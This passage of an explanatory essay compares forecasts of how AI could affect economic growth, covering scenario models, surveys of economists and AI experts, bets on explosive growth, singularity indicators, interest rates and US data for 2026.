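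| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The TFP gain comes from almost the same formula as Acemoglu's. With labour's share of income at 60%, the substantial scenario gives approximately

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%

The 0.45 is the table's 36% fall in cost, expressed on a logarithmic scale. The modest scenario's 0.7% is close to Acemoglu's result, but it takes six years instead of ten.

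GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP, because work that moves from people to AI requires more machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. The extra capital adds more to GDP than the TFP gain does, though unemployment of nearly 12% cancels part of the benefit.

Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so human work that AI doesn't improve limits the overall gain. The exact value makes little difference to TFP in these scenarios. With the extreme scenario's other inputs, an elasticity of 0.3 gives a gain of 12% and an elasticity of 0.9 gives 15%. The elasticity would matter much more if AI became almost free. Cutting the cost of the same 30% of work by 99% instead of 55% would give a gain of 31% with the lower elasticity and 99% with the higher one. A forecaster using Hulten's theorem can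 therefore ignore the elasticity only while the savings are moderate.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the middle one is not their best guess. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply results close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that about 10% of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario. These shares are poor substitutes for probabilities, because about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, although trials had already measured savings.

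The economists who reviewed a draft also disagreed. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

The scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop in 2030. They also leave out strong feedback from research. In the model, research spending grows only in line with GDP, apart from a trend that would have occurred anyway, and new ideas do not improve AI. Even in the extreme scenario, AI therefore adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model doesn't predict such progress, so the forecaster has to represent it by assuming larger savings and wider use.

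Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* compares the modest scenario to the internet and the substantial one to the internet and electricity arriving at once. Electricity alone would be enough for the substantial scenario by Aghion and Bunel's figures, because an extra 1.3 percentage points of growth a year for six years raises output per worker by about 8%. Neither technology is a precedent for the extreme scenario.

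### When AI spreads faster or does new work

A forecast based on past technologies assumes that AI will take about as long to spread and raise productivity as they did, and that the gain will be about as large. But factory owners waited decades to replace buildings designed for steam, while a firm can start using AI on the computers it already has. If AI delivered the 14% gain in three years instead of ten, it would add 4.4 points a year to growth instead of 1.3, and growth would then fall back. The forecast would get the total right but badly underestimate peak growth. Fast adoption doesn't guarantee fast gains, though, because firms may still need years to reorganise their work.

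The task formula uses data on today's cost shares to estimate a total gain, but it doesn't determine how long that gain takes to arrive. Acemoglu assumes ten years, as do Aghion and Bunel, and they divide the total by ten to get an annual figure. If Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% arrived in five years instead, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year. Using the formula also requires assuming that savings measured in a few trials apply to much of the economy, and that today's tasks are the ones that matter.

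That last assumption fails if AI does work that nobody did before. A company might have AI check every contract it has ever signed each time the law changes. If no company paid lawyers to do this, the task's share of GDP is zero, so the estimated gain is also zero, whatever the saving. Penn Wharton warns that its forecast excludes new products and improvements in quality. Korinek and colleagues allow for new human tasks in cognitive jobs, but these tasks only replace some of the work that people lose and add no separate gain to output.

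Research is the most important case. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu leaves out the channels that matter most, and that greater use of computing in research could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel agree that AI could permanently raise growth by helping people find new ideas, but they are more cautious about when this will happen. For example, an AI system can propose millions of new materials, but scientists still have to make and test them before factories can use them.

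## Comparing the rival forecasts and checking them against new data

Forecasts of AI's effect range from almost no extra growth to more than 30% a year. Most economists are near the bottom, while many people who work at AI companies are near the top. The two groups have surveyed each other, argued and bet money. There are now a few years of economic data to compare with their forecasts.

### A survey of economists and AI experts

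*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents spent an average of about eight hours each forecasting the American economy.

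Respondents first gave the growth rates they expected, then the rates they would expect if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability. Research that once took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how widely firms would use it. The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years before each date.

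| Group | Expected, 2030 | Rapid AI progress, 2030 | Expected, 2050 | Rapid AI progress, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth of 2.5% is slightly above most official forecasts, which are close to 2%. The median economist's forecast of 3.5% under rapid progress is more surprising. It is below the United States average from 1951 to 1973, while growth models suggest that machines able to do nearly all work would raise growth far above its past range.

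The economists' other answers help explain this. They expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, but that takes only about half a percentage point a year off growth. Slow adoption matters more. Even with such capable AI, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. Economists also expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57%, as they would if those jobs were weak links. In their written explanations, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they cite the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy.

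The median forecasts are also very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gives an 80% chance that growth around 2050 will be between 1% and 7%. For AI experts, the range is 2.3% to 9.3%.

The sample is small and may not be typical. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. Two of the 69 economists came from the group of especially prominent ones, such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that displaying past growth figures next to the questions may have drawn answers towards those figures.

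Later results are consistent with this. In a separate panel in February 2026, respondents gave rapid AI progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were about the same. In October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported a newer finding from the institute that roughly four in five people in each group thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030.

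### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham concluded from published forecasts that the disagreement is mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own doubt about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
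| Disagreement about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own doubt about the pace of AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% |

Economists therefore disagree far more about how AI would affect the economy than about how fast it will improve. But each economist's own uncertainty accounts for much more of the variation than either disagreement does.

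The 0.3% is so small partly because these economists think rapid progress would make little difference to growth. A quarter of them put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, the gap between those probabilities changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If it raised growth to 20%, the same gap would change expected growth by about 2.3 points, and the pace of AI would be a major source of disagreement. The result applies to economists who already doubt that AI can transform growth, so Cunningham could still be right about the gap between them and AI companies.

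The three scenarios are also broad. Two economists who both imagine rapid progress may expect robots with different abilities, and Karger and colleagues' method would count that as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small because respondents who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

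More discussion does not seem to bring forecasters closer to agreement. In 2022, the institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median was initially 5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. The two groups then exchanged arguments, with rewards for clear explanations and for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' median was unchanged. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

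According to the essay, people reasonably keep the beliefs they started with because arguments about explosive growth are weak evidence. Models contribute to this because they can support either side. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces either ordinary or explosive growth, depending on its inputs.

### What AI insiders predict

Moll and Imas collect some of the boldest forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Aschenbrenner wrote that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100% a year, but the phrase could also describe two doublings in a decade, which would take only 15% a year.

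Jack Clark of Anthropic has argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions. Reaching that level from about $30 trillion would require growth of roughly 10% a year for four years, or less real growth if the $44 trillion includes inflation.

Economists who expect a clear boost from AI still forecast much less. Gad Levanon expects growth to average 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The next table shows how large the economy would be after ten years at each growth rate.

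| Forecaster | Annual growth | Size of the economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Median economist in the survey | 2.5% | 1.3 times |
| Levanon | 3–4% | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 1.5 to 1.6 times |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 2.6 to 4 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 14 times |

Not everyone who builds a model of explosive growth expects it soon. Cunningham reports that Ege Erdil, one of GATE's developers, says he doesn't personally predict that American growth will average 30% over the next ten years.

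### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. But they argue that growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to all hold: automation is fast and reaches the whole economy; people keep spending heavily on what machines produce; there are buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest; AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the gain; and automated research makes technology advance explosively.

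They attach no probabilities to these assumptions. If the five were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, there would be a 17% chance that all of them held. The chance of growth passing 10% would be higher if some assumptions holding made the others more likely to hold, or if growth could pass 10% without one of them.

The speed of automation is probably the hardest condition to meet. Moll and Imas expect AI to affect GDP with "long and variable lags", a phrase Milton Friedman used about monetary policy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The best counterargument is that AI can spread faster than earlier machines. Matthew Barnett, who has bet on explosive growth, points out that people can copy software very cheaply,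 so the number of AI workers can grow much faster than a human population (quoted in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*).

Jones and Tonetti's method gives a rough estimate of how fast automation would have to proceed for the economy to grow 10% a year. With their elasticity of 0.3, machines would have to take over about 6.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With GATE's higher elasticity of 0.61, the required rate falls to 3.7%. The average since 1950 is 1.7%, and the rate in computer manufacturing was 4.2%, so the whole economy would have to automate at nearly the pace of computer manufacturing, or well above it. That would be extraordinary, but 30% growth would require much faster automation.

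Whether people will keep spending on automated goods is the weak-links problem again. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs, and "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them. Like haircuts in the earlier example, these could take up a growing share of spending. Carollo and colleagues find that data-centre construction has already pushed up the price of memory chips, a scarce input.

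Erdil and Besiroglu answer the point about human services well, since output still rises eightfold in their most pessimistic case. That is growth of 15% a year if the rise takes 15 years, but less than 9% if it takes 25. Weak links might therefore allow double-digit growth, but only if automation is fast.

The assumption about buyers concerns who will have money to spend, since wages may fall if machines replace workers. In one scenario by Korinek and Suh that Cunningham lists, full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year while wages drop by about 85%. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, that automation on this scale would raise the share of output going to investment and shrink the consumer market as a share of the economy. AI companies might then earn too little from innovation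 to continue it.

However, the income that workers lose goes to the owners of machines, who can spend it or invest it in more machines, and both count as demand. Imas himself discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Trammell. More investment also builds the machine workforce faster. *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the growth rate depends on how saving responds to automation. Saving is therefore a source of uncertainty, but it could raise growth as well as lower it.

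Cyber incidents alone would have to destroy more than 4% of output every year, or about $1.3 trillion in a $30 trillion economy, to bring growth down from 15% to 10%. AI can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Incidents might do more harm to growth indirectly, if governments responded by restricting the use of AI.

The assumption about research has the most evidence in its favour, since METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. But Trammell and Korinek argue that double-digit growth may not depend on that assumption if machines take over production. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell complains that the debate has focused too much on one family of models, in which a lack of research limits technology. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario also reaches 15% growth in 2030 with almost no contribution from new ideas.

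AI does only 30% of all work in the extreme scenario, which counts against the claim that all five assumptions must hold. A single year of double-digit growth doesn't require all of them. Moll and Imas are more convincing about lasting growth, because an economy can keep growing that fast only if machines continue to take over new tasks quickly and people continue to spend on what the machines produce.

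Moll and Imas suggest that people at AI companies extrapolate from what they see around them to the rest of the economy. That is plausible, since software work is unusually easy to automate. Economists may make a similar mistake when they extrapolate from the past, because nearly all the growth they have studied happened while machines still needed people.

### Bets on fast growth

In August 2026, Moll and four other people agreed to bet on whether American real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen also bet on fast growth, staking $25,000 each against Andrew Ho's $200,000.

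The fast-growth side wins if output per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, recoveries from recessions don't count. AI systems don't count as people, even if official statistics someday include them in the population.

At odds of 4 to 1, someone who bets on fast growth breaks even on average if its probability is 20%, because a 20% chance of winning $4 offsets an 80% chance of losing $1. Both sides have a reason to bet if one thinks the probability is higher than 20% and the other thinks it is lower, so the 20% falls between their forecasts and is not the forecast of either.

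Even that reading is a little too simple, because most people would be richer in a world of explosive growth, and an extra dollar would be worth less to them. If it were worth half as much, the fast-growth side would need a 33% chance of winning to break even. This matters less for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity that works on AI risks. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), an economist sides with Moll but considers the disagreement genuine.

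Because the threshold is so high, the fast-growth side would lose even if output per person grew by 10% a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2033, which would almost double it. A loss would therefore not show whether Levanon's 3–4% or the lower end of Amodei's range was more accurate. Even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario is close to the threshold. In that scenario, GDP grows by 15.4% in the year to 2030, which is only 14.8% per person if the population grows by 0.5%. Explosive growth that began in 2034 would also come too late to count.

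Barnett made an earlier bet with Ted Sanders that covers the whole world and a longer period. Barnett wins if either GWP or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. The energy condition is useful because it doesn't depend on price indexes. Sanders staked $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000, so the break-even probability is again 20%. Both amounts are invested in a fund that tracks the American stock market, which partly protects the winner if growth makes everyone rich.

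The economist Bryan Caplan accepted a similar bet at the same odds, without the energy condition. In Bet On It, he argues that politics is the bottleneck AI is least likely to remove, since getting building permits can take a decade. He asks how world output could more than double in a year under such rules, but the bet requires a rise of only 30%. His point about permits better explains why growth might start late than why it could never be fast anywhere.

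### Nordhaus's signs of an approaching singularity

Bets take years to settle, so economists have also looked for earlier signs. William Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether the American economy is approaching a singularity. They follow from the idea that information technology can drive explosive growth only if it can replace other inputs easily enough.

If the economy is approaching a singularity, people should spend a rising share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper, capital should receive a growing share of income, and productivity growth should keep rising. In the 2021 version of his paper, Nordhaus found that most of these tests failed. A few indicators were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity.

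More recent figures are still mixed.

| Indicator | What it should do before a singularity | Recent American figures |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | Keep rising | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, against 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 |
| Capital's share of business income | Keep rising | 42% in 2023, against an average of 35% since 1950 |
| Computers' share of business income | Rise as computing gets cheaper | Fell from 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0% in 2023 |
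| Investment in computing | Grow faster than the economy | Rising sharply |

The rise in capital's share of income is the clearest change in the expected direction, but it has been slow and can continue for a long time without explosive growth. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist in the 2026 survey expects workers' share of income to fall from about 55% in 2025 to 45% in 2050.

The data-centre boom probably raises the investment indicator, but it is doubtful evidence of a singularity. Nordhaus's argument requires computing's share of spending to rise as computing gets cheaper. Carollo and colleagues find that high demand from firms has raised the prices of some inputs, such as memory chips. When spending rises partly because of higher prices, the increase is little evidence of how easily computing replaces other inputs.

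Like most historical evidence, these tests can be slow to reflect change. Nordhaus extrapolated from decades in which computers did narrow jobs, so a sudden improvement in AI's abilities would not appear in his trends until firms had started to use them.

### What interest rates imply

Market prices reflect what investors expect, so they might show signs of a growth explosion before it happens. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation, should already be high if investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Those who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so either belief should raise real interest rates.

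A standard formula for the first effect is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now rather than later. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone as they get richer. With impatience of 1% a year and a θ of 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, while expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Actual government borrowing rates have often been below what the formula predicts, so a large change in rates is better evidence of expected growth than their level.

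Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in 2023 that markets were not expecting transformative AI within about 30 years. Interest rates since then don't suggest that investors have become convinced otherwise. According to *华尔街集体预警* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, American mortgage rates were close to 7% in early December 2026, and forecasters expected core inflation of 2.4–2.7% in late 2027. That implies a real mortgage rate of about 4.5%, and the government borrows at lower rates than homeowners do. If investors confidently expected double-digit growth, even the government would have to pay a real rate far above 4.5%.

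Interest rates are much less informative about a growth explosion that investors consider possible but unlikely, because a bond's owner will still need the money if growth stays ordinary. Suppose there is a 20% chance that growth will make people so rich within 30 years that the payment from a 30-year bond is worth almost nothing to them. The bond then loses about 20% of its value today, which raises its annual interest rate by only 0.7 percentage points.

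| Chance of an explosion within 30 years | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.7% |

Many other things can move rates by 0.7 points. Economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate two or three times over the following four months to control inflation, and AI companies' borrowing for data centres can also push rates up. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Current rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not think an explosion is near-certain, but we can't tell from them whether investors put the probability at 2% or 20%, and investors might also be wrong.

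### American growth in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over 1% during the quarter itself, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that growth in the previous quarter was 2.2%. Forecasters at large banks expect 2.6% for the whole year, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports.

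Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The economists in the survey expect about the same growth for 2030 without rapid AI progress, and 3.2% with it. Productivity has grown faster than its average since 2007, but Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far.

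AI has contributed more clearly through spending. The economist Jason Furman estimates that the data-centre build-out alone raised GDP by about 0.3%. If that entire gain came in a single year with 2.6% growth, the economy would still have grown 2.3% without it. The estimate covers the construction and equipping of data centres, but not what firms produce with the AI that runs in them.

Someone who holds the continuity view can read these numbers as an ordinary investment boom, since productivity growth is within its historical range and most firms have barely changed how they work. Someone who expects a break can answer that investment has to come first, because AI workers need chips to produce anything, and that the productivity J-curve makes early gains look smaller than they are. Growth on a hyperbolic path also looks normal for a long time before it accelerates sharply.

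The figures therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Suppose productivity growth this ordinary in 2026 has a 70% chance under the continuity view and a 60% chance under the discontinuity view. A forecaster who began with 20% confidence in the discontinuity view should lower it only to about 18%.

The investment boom could soon add less to growth. The same banks expect the economy to grow by 1.9–2.5% in 2027, mainly because AI investment is passing its period of fastest growth. Rising investment can still lower GDP growth if it rises by less than the year before. If investment goes from $400 billion to $800 billion one year and to $1,100 billion the next, it adds $400 billion to demand in the first year but only $300 billion in the second. JPMorgan's economists compare the economy to a plane flying on one engine, though they expect only a mild slowdown.

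The macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) see little risk of a recession soon, and their most common answer for when the next one will start is 2029 or later. They consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause. For now, the largest data-centre companies plan to spend $500 billion more than they did in 2026. A collapse would show that investors had expected profits too soon, but not whether AI can eventually transform growth.

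Musk has made a forecast that is easier to check. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) reports that in September he guessed AI would roughly double American growth to about 4% in 2027. The banks' range is far enough below 4% for the official figures to show who was closer. Even if Musk is right about total growth, output per hour will better show whether AI is making work more productive or companies are just building more data centres.

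The Anthropic Institute's scenarios diverge mostly after 2027, so figures for 2028 and 2029 will be a much stronger test than any published so far. They could rule out the extreme scenario happening on the schedule it gives, but they could not rule out explosive growth in the 2040s.
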